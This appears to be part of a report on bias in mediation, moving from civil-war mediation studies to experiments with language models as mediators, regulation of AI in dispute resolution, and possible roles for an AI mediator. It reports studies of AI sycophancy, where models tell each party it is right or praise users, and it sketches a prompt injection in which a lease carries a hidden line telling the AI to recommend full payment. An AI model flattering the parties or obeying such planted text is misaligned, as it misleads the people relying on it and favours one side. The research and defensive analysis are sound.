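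*Research on Bias in Mediation* (2013) summarises the peace researcher Isak Svensson's findings on civil wars. In data on internal conflicts from 1989 to 2003, mediators who favoured the government were particularly effective in bringing about settlements. His explanation is that a peace deal gives rebels recognition and power, which the government fears they will misuse. Rebels partly calm that fear by accepting the government's friend as mediator. According to *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (Menninga, 2024), mediators who favoured the rebels had no effect on whether the sides reached agreement.

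Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, examined the contents of 124 peace agreements signed between 1989 and 2004. He argued that neutral mediators, who get involved mainly to end the war, have an incentive to rush an agreement at the expense of its quality, while biased mediators take the time to protect the side they favor. As he expected, agreements reached with biased mediators were more likely to include power-sharing, security guarantees from outside powers and provisions on justice.

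Earlier research had linked these features to lasting peace, but counting clauses doesn't show whether the peace lasted. Some clauses also harmed victims of human rights abuses, who seldom took part in the negotiations. Mediators who favoured a government were more likely to produce an amnesty for the government's side, which, Svensson points out, makes it easier for leaders to stop fighting but lets the abusers go free.

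According to Menninga, Burcu Savun argued in a 2008 article in *International Studies Quarterly* that a mediator's relative bias matters more than its absolute bias. Absolute bias is how closely the mediator is tied to one side, while relative bias takes account of its ties to both. A country that sells weapons to a government looks biased towards it, but less so if it also sells weapons to the rebels.

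Menninga studied attempts to mediate civil wars between 1989 and 2005, almost half of which involved several mediators. Teams that included a friend of each side were more likely to get an agreement, but only if they were small. This fits Kydd's theory well, since each side then has a mediator whose warnings it can believe. Balanced teams also affected whether the agreement stopped the violence, though not in the way she had expected.

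Other studies suggest that bias is only part of the explanation. Lee (2013), in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*, found that a mediator's impartiality and interest in the dispute mattered only when added together. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels, in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, argue that diplomats who know the country and the combatants well are more effective, partly because the combatants find it harder to mislead them.

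### Mediators choose their cases

None of these researchers could assign mediators to wars at random. Warring parties tend to seek mediation when they can't settle by themselves, and Menninga notes that mediators therefore get the hardest cases. Mediators also choose which conflicts to take on, and Svensson reports that insiders, such as religious and civic leaders from the country at war, improve the chance of a settlement but tend to take on the easiest conflicts.

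Suppose that biased and neutral mediators are equally skilled and settle 60 per cent of easy conflicts and 20 per cent of hard ones. If the biased mediators take 30 easy conflicts and 10 hard ones, they settle 20 out of 40. If the neutrals take 10 easy and 30 hard, they settle 12 out of 40. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that bias works. Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as how long a war has lasted, but they may not know that a neighbouring government stayed out because it knew privately that the rebel commander would never sign.

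Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. This would help explain why biased mediators are so common even if they are not very effective. But his argument depends on biased mediators being relatively ineffective, and his evidence for that is qualitative.

The studies show that a partisan can mediate a war and get an agreement, so a mediator doesn't have to be impartial to succeed, but this doesn't mean a warring party should prefer a partisan. Svensson and Rauchhaus may disagree because they used different definitions, because they studied different conflicts or because mediators choose which cases to take. More data of the same kind is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

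### Wanting a settlement is also a bias

The clearest common finding of the models is the danger of a mediator who wants an agreement but doesn't care about its terms, and Svensson's findings on hurried neutral mediators suggest that this happens in practice. A private mediator rarely cares how much rent a tenant pays, but she often has a stake in whether the case settles. Courts may send her more cases and lawyers may hire her again if she gets settlements, and she may see a case without an agreement as a failure. The ban on contingent fees removes the most obvious financial stake, but a mediator on a flat fee can still build her career on a high settlement rate.

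The usual test of impartiality, whether the mediator would treat the other side the same way, doesn't detect this bias. A mediator can exaggerate to each side how hard the other will fight. She has treated them alike, but the harm falls mainly on whoever had the better alternative to agreement. If she frightens both sides away from court, the landlord may avoid a case he would have lost, and the tenant without heating may lose $3,500.

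Ranking mediators by settlement rate makes this worse, because the mediator who misleads a trusting A will rank highest. A mediation programme could instead ask the parties some months later whether what the mediator told them about the other side turned out to be true, and treat a session that ended without agreement as a possible success.

Kydd's work on trust is relevant to the argument between Susskind and Stulberg. Stulberg feared that people would stop confiding in a mediator who might refuse to help with a bad deal. But in Kydd's one-off case, a mediator can be believed when she vouches for somebody only if she is willing to see the deal fail. This doesn't settle the argument, because Kydd uses "exploitation" to mean breaking a deal rather than striking an unfair one. It does suggest that a mediator gains some credibility by being prepared to let the talks fail, and that a landlord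 and a tenant could both reasonably ask her how often she lets that happen.

### From wars to private disputes

Milosevic knew whose side Russia was on, but parties to a rent dispute or a divorce usually know nothing about the mediator's sympathies. Kydd worried that nobody would believe a mediator who was too keen on agreement, but in private disputes people may believe such a mediator too readily. If the mediator in the *Valchine* divorce exaggerated the cost of fighting for the pensions to get a signature, this hurt the wife because she trusted him.

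Kydd's theory depends on a party knowing that the mediator is on its side. It therefore does not support undeclared bias, such as any that may have caused the gap between Anglo and minority claimants in Albuquerque.

Governments also have tools that private mediators lack. A great power can offer aid, threaten sanctions or send troops to guarantee a truce, so some of the apparent benefit of bias may come from power instead. In a private dispute, a judge can usually decide the matter if the talks fail, so the parties can learn about their prospects from the law as well as from each other. A lawyer can tell them more about those prospects than someone on the other side who is friendly with the mediator could.

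A party's own lawyer is the closest equivalent of Chernomyrdin in private disputes. If A's lawyer says, "They really will go to trial, so raise the offer," A has good reason to believe it, unless the lawyer's fee gives him a reason to settle quickly. When each side has a lawyer and the mediator is neutral, the arrangement resembles Menninga's balanced teams, and neither party needs the mediator to take sides. A party without a lawyer has no such adviser, and if the mediator tries to fill that role, the other party no longer has a neutral mediator.

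Kydd's findings about repeated dealings apply best to people who already know each other. He cites Paul Wehr and John Paul Lederach, who found that people in Central American conflicts often preferred a mediator from their own community, even one with ties to one side, because the mediator would still live among them after the agreement. Two brothers splitting a family business might do better with an uncle they both trust than with a stranger, even if everyone knows the uncle is fonder of the younger brother. Under the *Model Standards*, though, the uncle might have to step aside even if both brothers wanted him.

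## How do AI systems behave as mediators?

People who take a dispute to an AI system do not know whether it favours one of them, or favours whoever is typing, so they have to rely on researchers' tests. Most of these tests involve large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce plausible replies to what people write. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Developers can also give a model standing instructions, called a prompt, such as to stay neutral and leave the decision to the parties.

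### Early tests without real parties

*LLMediator* (2023) describes a prototype chat platform for two people in a dispute, for example over a broken camera. OpenAI's GPT-4 could reword an angry message, draft a message for a human mediator to send, or potentially intervene by itself.

In *Robots in the Middle*, Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) used this framework to compare a later model, GPT-4o, with people. They wrote 50 short disputes of four messages each, over matters such as noise and missing parcels. For each dispute, a person and the model each chose up to three kinds of intervention from a list of 13 based on Canadian government guidance, then wrote a message to the parties. Evaluators who did not know whose work they were rating judged the model's choices at least as good as the person's in 62 per cent of cases, and its messages at least as good in 84 per cent.

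The 62 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because it includes nine cases in which the evaluators saw no difference. They preferred the model's choices in 22 cases and the person's in 19. The result for the messages is stronger, since the evaluators preferred the model's outright in 60 per cent of cases and tended to rate them as more neutral. But the researchers, who had no experience of mediation, wrote the competing messages themselves and sometimes told a party that he was at fault.

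In one dispute, B had posted a picture of A online and refused to delete it. The human-written message told B to delete it because keeping it without A's consent was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a different picture that both of them liked. The evaluator preferred GPT-4o's message, which is more tactful but does not mention that A may have a legal right to have the picture removed. A tactful message to the tenant without heating could likewise leave out the legal information she needs.

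Another system from 2024, the Habermas Machine of Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, helps groups discuss social or political questions. It drafts several possible group statements, predicts how much each member would like each one, and ranks them (Bergen and Kraus, 2026, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*). This is related to mediation, but people who endorse a statement about a political question do not have to settle a dispute with each other, such as who pays for a broken boiler.

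### Disputes with a human party

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested a model as a mediator in 164 live disputes. In their scenario, a buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the wrong one arrived. The seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They can negotiate over a refund, the two reviews and apologies.

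People recruited online played the sellers. GPT-4o played every buyer, because the researchers wanted disputes heated enough to need a mediator. Beforehand, each seller divided 100 points among the issues to show which mattered most. Some sellers then had a GPT-5 mediator, some had an untrained person, and some had no mediator. These were the results:

| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement | Seller's negative emotion after the mediator spoke | Chances to intervene used to suggest a trade-off |
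|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 47.3% | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | 38% |
| Untrained person | 50 | 58.0% | No significant change | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% | No significant change | Not applicable |

The differences in how many disputes ended without agreement were not statistically significant, but a real difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected in groups of this size. The evidence on emotion is better, but it relies on another model, GPT-4.1, to score the anger, fear and sadness in each message. Its scores agreed moderately well with people's for anger but hardly at all for fear and sadness.

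GPT-5 also did better at finding joint gains. When the two sides cared about different things, sellers scored more points with GPT-5 as mediator than with a human. The two sides' combined points were also higher with GPT-5, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In one message, GPT-5 proposed that the buyer return the jersey for a full refund and pay the return postage, and that both sides post neutral updates to their reviews. Hale and Gratch suggest that models may lean towards evaluative mediation because they propose terms so readily.

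Any agreement in the experiment was worth more than none, because a seller who walked away got no bonus. In a real dispute, a party may do better in court, so the experiment cannot show whether a mediator talks people into settlements they should refuse. The human mediators also received a bonus only if the parties agreed, which resembles the contingent fee that the *Model Standards* discourage. Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had ranked the issues, while a real mediator has to get the parties to reveal this. Hale and Gratch reported the sellers' points and emotions, but not whether the sellers were satisfied or thought the process was fair.

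Their prompt also listed "unreasonable demands" as a reason to intervene, although Stulberg's mediator may not call a demand unreasonable. A model following this prompt has to decide for itself what is reasonable, and the parties cannot see how it decided.

### A private talk with one party

Bergen and Kraus studied the talk a mediator may have with one party before the joint session. They cite Wissler and Hinshaw's survey of over 1,000 mediators, in which 34 per cent skipped substantive talks of this kind in civil cases and 61 per cent did so in family cases. A cheap automated system for these talks could therefore be useful.

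In one study, 38 students imagined they were about to negotiate with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked to a system built from GPT-4o for eight to ten minutes, and the other 18 talked to a professional mediator for the same length of time. The system used GPT-4o for several separate tasks, including guessing what the student cared about, writing replies, and checking each reply before sending it. At the end, it wrote a summary for a human mediator.

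The students' trust in the mediator rose similarly on a five-point scale, from 2.80 to 3.47 with the system and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human mediators. Both groups also became more confident that everyone could reach a good outcome. Only the human mediators significantly improved students' confidence in their own negotiating, and only the system significantly improved their sense that they could stay true to their principles. Neither made students feel significantly better prepared to understand the roommates' views. The system was better than the human mediators at guessing how the students would rate their own preferences.

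The system also praised or agreed with the students more often than the human mediators did, in 36.6 per cent of its messages compared with 18.9 per cent of theirs. Students who used the system raised their ratings of how much the three issues mattered to them by 0.20 points on average, while those who talked to a person lowered theirs by 0.36. The students who used the system seem to have become a little more attached to their positions, although preparation is supposed to make people more flexible.

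Bergen and Kraus then changed the prompt to make the model affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask what a roommate might think. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent. The rise in trust, from 3.00 to 3.41, was no longer significant, though the group was small. A system that people like less may be a better mediator, so a service that relies on users' ratings could undo this kind of correction.

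The roommates were fictional, so no negotiation followed these talks. The prompt also told the model to introduce itself as the student's mediator and to disclose that it was an AI only if the student asked. A real party might want to know that a mediator is an AI before confiding in it.

### When models play the parties too

Human participants are slow and expensive to recruit, so some researchers also use models as the parties. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six exercises from Harvard Law School's negotiation teaching materials, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer negotiate a contract for a new drug. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played every party. GPT-4.1 mediated with either a simple prompt or one based on mediation theory, and the researchers also ran the exercises without a mediator.

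GPT-4.1 also scored how far the parties agreed on each topic as the talks went on. The table shows how many percentage points the average score rose from the first ten turns to the last ten. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations.

| How the researchers told the parties to behave | No mediator | Simple mediator | Mediator using theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
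| Avoiding difficult subjects | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No particular style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The mediator that used theory helped most when the parties were competing, but parties who avoided difficult subjects made more progress without a mediator. Liu and colleagues think frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is already forming. They did not include a human mediator for comparison.

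They also had GPT-4.1 rate the quality of each intervention, and found almost no correlation between this rating and whether agreement rose over the next few turns (0.01, where 1 is a perfect match). They suggest that stubborn parties may reject good advice, and that good mediation sometimes brings a hidden disagreement into the open. The weak correlation is also a reason for caution about *Robots in the Middle*, whose evaluators judged messages that no party ever answered.

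Agreement scores are also limited because they rise when a weaker party gives in. For example, they would show complete agreement if the tenant without heating agreed to pay the full $6,000.

*From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) used simulated users in online arguments and found that commercial models such as GPT and Claude judged the disputes and steered the users better than open-source models did. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes a system that lets legal researchers vary the conditions of a mediation while models play the disputants and the mediator. People who had passed the national legal examination helped check how well the system's automatic scores matched human judgment. These simulations are useful for finding faults cheaply, but they cannot show whether a real party, such as a tenant who could lose her home, would feel able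 to refuse a settlement.

### Siding with whoever is typing

Language models often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, tested eight models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. When readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, the models excused the behaviour in 42 per cent of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 18 to 65 per cent. For example, when someone had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree because a park had no bins, GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

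Reddit readers can be wrong too, so a stricter test is whether a model contradicts itself. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four chatbots 1,000 quarrels twice, once from each side's point of view. In one version of a quarrel, a 15-year-old complains that a mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The chatbot had to answer only whether the writer was at fault. The researchers counted a pair as sycophantic if the chatbot cleared both writers.

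The researchers also compared using a model through its public website with using it through the direct connection for software developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, cleared both sides in 82.3 per cent of pairs through the developers' connection but in 43.0 per cent on its website. ChatGPT cleared both sides more often on its website, by 24.2 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the website test three times, the chatbots gave the same result each time for 91.4 per cent of the pairs, so chance explains little of the difference between the website and the developers' connection.

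A company that builds a mediation service will usually use the developers' connection, and these results suggest that tests of the public website are not a reliable guide to how a model behaves there, or vice versa. The service's own prompt may change the rate again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model given a strongly sycophantic persona cleared both sides in 998 of 1,591 pairs, about 63 per cent. DeepSeek exceeded that rate through the developers' connection without any such persona, though the two studies differed in their set-up.

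Training seems to be part of the cause. Developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, and Cheng and colleagues found that datasets of such choices reward sycophancy. They also found that some forms of sycophancy are hard to remove with new instructions or further training. Bergen and Kraus reduced praise with a new prompt, but praising someone less is a smaller change than telling them they are wrong.

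In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI model or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.

### Why this matters in a caucus

Sycophancy can do particular harm in a caucus, where a mediator hears one side's account with nobody there to dispute it. A good human mediator uses the privacy to raise doubts, as Burns did when he went through the cost of a court case with the landlord, Maureen. A sycophantic system is likely to make the party more confident in their case instead.

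Suppose the tenant without heating has learned about her defence. With the 80 per cent chance of success and the $500 trial costs assumed earlier, she and the landlord would both gain from any settlement between $2,700 and $3,700.

Now suppose each of them talks privately to a system that agrees with them. The tenant then thinks her chance is 95 per cent, while the landlord thinks it is only 60 per cent. She expects to owe 0.95 × $2,500 + 0.05 × $6,000, or $2,675, so she will pay at most $3,175 to avoid a trial. He expects to receive $3,900 and will accept no less than $3,400. They no longer have a figure both would accept, so they go to court.

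The usual test of impartiality misses a mediator that tells each side it is in the right, just as it misses one that frightens both sides into settling. The parties may also find out later what the mediator told each of them, and then neither will trust it.

If the tenant does not know about her defence, a system that accepts what she says may put her in more danger. Cheng and colleagues found that models accepted the assumptions in a request for advice in 90 per cent of their answers, compared with 60 per cent of human answers. If she writes that she owes $6,000 and wants to pay by Friday, a model that accepts this will help her plan the payment instead of asking why she stopped paying.

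### Who speaks first and who writes better

A language model might help whoever speaks first, as Cobb and Rifkin thought human mediators do, or whoever writes more fluently. The sycophancy tests do not show whether it does, because the model read one person's account at a time, whereas a mediator in a joint session reads both.

The evidence is only suggestive. Tan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to choose interventions near the top of the list, and they cite earlier work showing that the order of options can affect a model's choice. But choosing from a list is different from judging between two people, and the study's human annotators showed a similar tendency.

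Researchers could easily test whether an AI mediator is impartial. They could take one rent dispute, reverse the order in which the parties speak, and compare the settlements that the model proposes. They could then rewrite one party's messages with poor spelling and short sentences while keeping every fact. If the proposed rent changed, the model would be responding to something other than the strength of the case.

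### What working mediators think

For *MedAIting with the Mediators* (2026), Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, for about an hour each. They recruited the mediators through public directories, law schools, a local mediation organisation and referrals from other mediators. The mediators had an average of 13.6 years' experience, mostly in workplace, family, business or small-claims disputes.

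Thirteen of the mediators described using caucuses, often to ask questions that would embarrass a party in front of the other, such as "Could you actually pay this?" Sixteen were interested in an AI system that would support a session without taking it over. A divorce mediator called Sophie said that people sometimes overestimate how well they would do elsewhere, and that she could not tell them so. She added, "AI can do that. I can't do that." The job requires telling people that they are too optimistic, and the evidence on sycophancy suggests that a model may be poorly suited to it.

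Another mediator, Lina, had a case in which an AI system suggested a settlement figure. The parties fixated on the number and the talks stalled. Human mediators' proposals can have the same effect, but a party may find it easier to dismiss a number when he can ask the person who proposed it for their reasons.

The researchers then imagined three AI assistants for mediators, based on cases from the interviews, but did not build or test them. One assistant would agree a plan with the mediators beforehand and privately alert them if they departed from it. This idea came from a case at a school where Central American and Armenian students had been fighting. The lead mediator, Caleb, brought in a junior colleague, Jose, who shared a background with the Central American students. Jose chatted to them in Spanish slang and began to judge what they had done, and the Armenian students withdrew.

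An assistant that warned Jose about the slang would serve Caleb's concern for impartiality, but it might also stop Jose from building trust with students who had little reason to talk. Garcia Ayala and colleagues conclude that such a system has to decide whether to put first the values of the lead mediator, the co-mediator, the parties, the institution hosting the mediation or the client who pays for it. Whatever the choice, the system will conflict with the values of at least one of them. The researchers based this argument on imagined designs and did not measure it.

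The argument is most persuasive about money. A company that charges for each agreement may design a system that closes cases quickly, which would favour the party that is ready to decide first. If the company relies on mediators' satisfaction scores, the system may learn to agree with mediators. A human mediator who charged by result would also be tempted to close cases quickly, but the parties could at least ask her how she is paid.

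Another imagined assistant would interview the parties separately and look for signs of domestic violence. The researchers warn that it could misread both people, because a practised abuser may sound calm and reasonable while a frightened victim sounds confused or hostile. They also describe a divorce mediator, Ana, whose clients sometimes knowingly give up property to leave an abusive marriage quickly. A system that ended the mediation whenever it detected violence would take that choice away from them.

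### What is in use, and what nobody has tested

The AI mediators in these experiments were research systems. Bergen and Kraus intend theirs to prepare parties for a human mediator, who would review its summaries. Eight of the mediators Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed wanted AI to help draft agreements, which one of them said can take seven hours. The same researchers report that draft guidelines for generative AI in mediation exist, but nobody enforces them yet.

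Many people already ask general chatbots for personal advice, so a party may come to mediation having described the dispute to ChatGPT and been told he was right. The human mediator then has to deal with the effects of a conversation she was not part of and cannot see.

None of these experiments tested an AI mediator with two people who had a real dispute and something of their own to lose. Hale and Gratch came closest, but one of the parties in their experiment was a model and the human mediators were novices. The experiments with human participants did not measure whether people thought the settlement was fair, kept to it, or still felt it was right six months later.

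These studies also did not test some of a mediator's most basic duties. A system that holds a caucus with each party will learn both sides' secrets, but none of the studies checked whether it reveals one side's secrets to the other. They didn't check whether a system would tell an unrepresented tenant about a legal defence, or whether it would do the same for a landlord.

They also did not compare what different groups of people received, as LaFree and Rack did in Albuquerque. This would be easier with an AI mediator than with a human one. A human mediator can't hear the same case a thousand times, but researchers could run one rent dispute through a model that many times, changing only the tenant's name, and see whether the proposed rent changes.

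## Which role should an AI mediating between parties adopt?

Anyone who builds an AI mediator has to decide what it owes the parties. Human mediators get much of the answer from codes and court rules. The rules on AI help less, because almost all of them are written for a human neutral who is in charge and uses the software as a tool.

### Rules for a person with a tool

The American Arbitration Association announced its *AAAi Standards* in May 2025, in *The AAAi Standards for Use of AI in ADR*, to replace principles from 2023. They cover the organisations that administer cases, the neutrals who handle them and the parties' advocates. Neutrals who use AI keep all their existing ethical duties. They should exercise their own judgment, check the software's output against the evidence and tell the parties how AI informs their work. Administrators should design systems with human oversight and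 keep people in control of critical decisions. The standards suit arbitrators better than mediators, since advice to rely on "direct review of evidence and reasoned deliberation" makes most sense for someone who has to decide the case.

In 2026 the National Center for Technology and Dispute Resolution and the International Council for Online Dispute Resolution issued guidance on AI for judges, lawyers, mediators and arbitrators. According to UMass Amherst (2026), where the centre is based, the guidance recommends that practitioners keep AI under consistent human oversight, disclose when they use it, and remain responsible for decisions they make with its help. It includes a checklist for assessing a tool's fairness, accessibility, legality and data handling before adopting it. The guidance builds on standards for online dispute resolution that the two bodies wrote in 2022 and the International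 Organization for Standardization adopted in 2025.

The AFCC family standards define technology to include artificial intelligence and large language models. Under these standards, a mediator should obtain every party's informed consent before using such tools, explain the alternatives, evaluate the tools regularly, and make sure that technology serves "to enhance the mediation process rather than define it". The standard on technology uses "shall" only for the duty to use it competently and keep up with changes.

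A family mediator who let a chatbot run the whole session would depart from that standard. But if a couple use a website with no human mediator, nobody is there to follow the standard. Adding a human supervisor also costs money. Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out that mediators would have to oversee an AI assistant, defend it to others and sometimes challenge it. In a quarrel over a $60 parcel, paying a person to check every message would use up most of the money saved by using AI.

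### Laws against letting a machine decide

California's Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes beyond guidance. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) describes it as the first American state law aimed specifically at how lawyers and arbitrators use generative AI. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI and must tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record.

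The bill's author wanted decisions "made by people, not algorithms". The law has no matching rule for mediators, who make no decisions to delegate. The distinction between deciding and proposing is less reassuring for a party without a lawyer. An arbitrator in California may not let a program decide that the tenant without heating owes $4,000, but the law does not stop a program from proposing $4,000 in mediation. The tenant may well think the computer has worked out what she owes.

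The law also forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI or to enter confidential information into a system that outsiders can access. A lawyer who mediates would first have to decide whether mediation is the practice of law, a question lawyers have long disputed. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) says the law does not clearly separate permitted assistance from forbidden delegation.

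The American Arbitration Association has introduced an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both parties must consent. The system summarises their submissions, invites them to comment on the summaries and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can revise. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports the association's claim that the system shortens a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an earlier version of the bill would keep the AI Arbitrator out of California-based cases. Mayer Brown reports that the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision to AI.

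A mediating system could copy the AI Arbitrator's practice of showing the parties its summary and asking for corrections. If the summary said that the tenant "withheld rent without reason", she could then mention the boiler.

Even if the parties consent, an arbitration decision made only by a machine might not be enforceable. Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, but that an award no human had signed off on would be questionable. David Horton, another law professor, thought that a state's complete ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with the same law. This dispute mostly doesn't affect mediation, because the parties bind themselves by signing the settlement, whoever or whatever suggested the terms.

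*The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* (Mondaq) says that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act treats AI in the administration of justice as high-risk, and that the strict compliance duties this brings would extend to automated decisions in arbitration. Those duties have not started. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. A program that only rewords angry messages seems far from the work of a court, but one that tells both sides how a judge would treat an unheated apartment is much closer. A mediation service could therefore face stricter duties because it informs people better.

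### Whom the model works for

AI developers also publish documents on how their models should treat people they are not working for. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes "principals" from everyone else. Claude acts on behalf of its principals and gives weight to their instructions. The principals are Anthropic, operators (businesses that build services on the model) and users (people who type into those services). Claude should also consider other people's interests, but it does not take orders from them.

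If Claude negotiates for a buyer, for example, the seller is not a principal. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest and considerate towards the seller, "but without representing their interests in the negotiation". On its face, the honesty requirement gives Claude less room to bluff than Rule 4.1 gives a lawyer. Anthropic's other example is a translator working for one of the two people in a conversation.

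Neither example fits a mediator. Suppose an independent mediation service builds its product on Claude, and a landlord and a tenant both use it. Claude then has to act on behalf of two users who want opposite things. The service can narrow Claude's role, for example by telling it to help the two communicate but not to advise either. Anthropic allows operators to restrict what Claude does for users, but not to turn it against users' basic interests.

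Some of Anthropic's limits on operators resemble rules for mediators. Claude should not deceive users in ways that could harm them, or manipulate them through tactics such as false urgency. If Claude told an exhausted couple they had five minutes to finish, as the mediator in the *Valchine* divorce did, it would break this rule unless the deadline was real. Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look for help elsewhere.

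When an operator's aims conflict with a user's, Anthropic intends Claude not to withhold information in ways that damage the user's interests. Read literally, this could require Claude to mention a legal defence that the tenant has never heard of. That would make it stricter than the 2005 *Model Standards*, in which no "shall" provision requires the mediator to speak. But a party can't enforce Anthropic's intentions, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to them.

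OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) deals with another danger, that a third party may mislead an assistant, for example through malicious instructions hidden in a website. Its remedy is a chain of command, which ranks the authority of the people who instruct the model. In mediation, the landlord might upload a lease containing a line that tells the AI to recommend full payment. A mediating system must treat that line as part of the document, not as an order. It also needs to treat the parties' own messages similarly, because neither party should be able to instruct it to favour one side.

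In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it does not train models to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A developer who decides which rent settlements are too unfair for its AI mediator to write down does the same thing on a smaller scale.

### Four possible roles

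An AI *facilitator* helps the parties talk and leaves the law and the terms to them. It can reword insults, list the issues and record what people agree. Stulberg's view of mediation supports this role, and Omar, a mediator interviewed by Garcia Ayala and colleagues, said, "The mediator's job is not to decide." Language models also sometimes invent legal authorities, and WilmerHale describes a federal appeals court disciplining lawyers whose briefs cited nonexistent cases. A facilitator that never mentions the law avoids this risk, but it also lets the tenant sign away $3,500.

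An *informing neutral* gives both sides the same account of the relevant law, checks that they understand it, and will not write up an agreement that falls below a minimum it stated at the start. It combines Waldman's norm-educating mediator with a minimum like the one in the family standards. Software is well suited to parts of this job because it can give every landlord and tenant the same explanation as often as needed, but an error in that explanation would reach everyone who read it. Sue Prince, who teaches law at Exeter, thinks predictive tools could help mediators test parties' expectations. In *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice*, she also warns that nobody can assume AI is neutral, because data and design choices shape its output and people often can't see how it reached a conclusion.

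With *separate representatives*, each side has its own AI adviser, and a neutral, either a person or another system, works between them. This copies mediation in which each party brings a lawyer, the arrangement Mark Helm assumed when he defended mediators' proposals. The tenant's adviser could tell her not to sign, which no neutral may do. But the advisers may differ in quality, and if each tends to agree with its own side, they may push the parties too far apart to settle.

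A *joint adviser* is a single system that owes each party a duty to advance their interests. Lawyers who acted as intermediaries under the ABA's former Rule 2.2 had much the same job. Waldman's belief that a mediator should help both parties do better than they would in court gives the role some support, though she was defending neutrals, not lawyers for both sides. Ella, another mediator in the interview study, describes two people who want the same orange, one for the pulp and the other for the rind. An adviser who hears both and is trying to help both will easily find that trade.

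A joint adviser's duties can conflict when the parties are bargaining over money. Suppose the landlord tells the adviser privately that he would take $2,700, and the tenant then asks it for the least he would accept. The adviser has a duty to tell her and a duty to him to keep it secret. Lawyers who represent several clients in a matter usually avoid this problem by allowing no secrets between those clients. A joint adviser would have to do the same and hold no private talks, which makes it a bad choice for couples in which one partner may be afraid of the other.

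| Role | Two equally informed people | Customer against the company running the system | AI agents on both sides | Outsiders who are affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Good fit | Lets the company profit from what the customer doesn't know | Passes messages and keeps a record | Asks whether outsiders might object |
| Informing neutral | Adds little, at little cost | Useful if someone independent sets its minimum | Checks the law and the people's consent | Refuses to write up seriously harmful terms |
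| Separate representatives and a neutral | Expensive, and may harden positions | Useful if the customer chooses her own | Already half in place | Only the neutral has reason to raise them |
| Joint adviser | Good at finding trades if nothing is secret | Unworkable while one party instructs it | Duplicates or undercuts the agents | May help both parties at the outsider's expense |

### Two people who know the same things

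Suppose two former flatmates are dividing a $1,200 deposit and some furniture. Both have read the lease and know the local law, and neither needs the money urgently. A facilitator works well here because the flatmates can catch each other's mistakes and would learn nothing new from a legal summary. Separate advisers would cost more and might lead to a lawsuit. If the two agree to share all their information, a joint adviser may do even better by noticing that one wants the sofa and the other wants the cash, but a facilitator could also suggest that trade if both ask for ideas.

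The way developers train a system can cause problems even in this simple case. A company that improves its system according to users' ratings may teach it to praise both flatmates. Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* reports a 2026 study in *Science* by Stanford researchers, in which participants trusted flattering answers more and were more likely to return to the system that gave them. Customers would therefore reward flattery. Rating the system by its settlement rate would be no better, for the same reasons as with human mediators. Keeping the flatmates in one shared conversation limits the damage, because the system can't easily tell each of them they are right when both can read everything it writes.

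The main weakness of the facilitator role is that a system starts without information on whether the parties are equally informed. The tenant believes she knows her position. So the choice of a default role depends on how often one party is missing something important and how reliable the legal information is.

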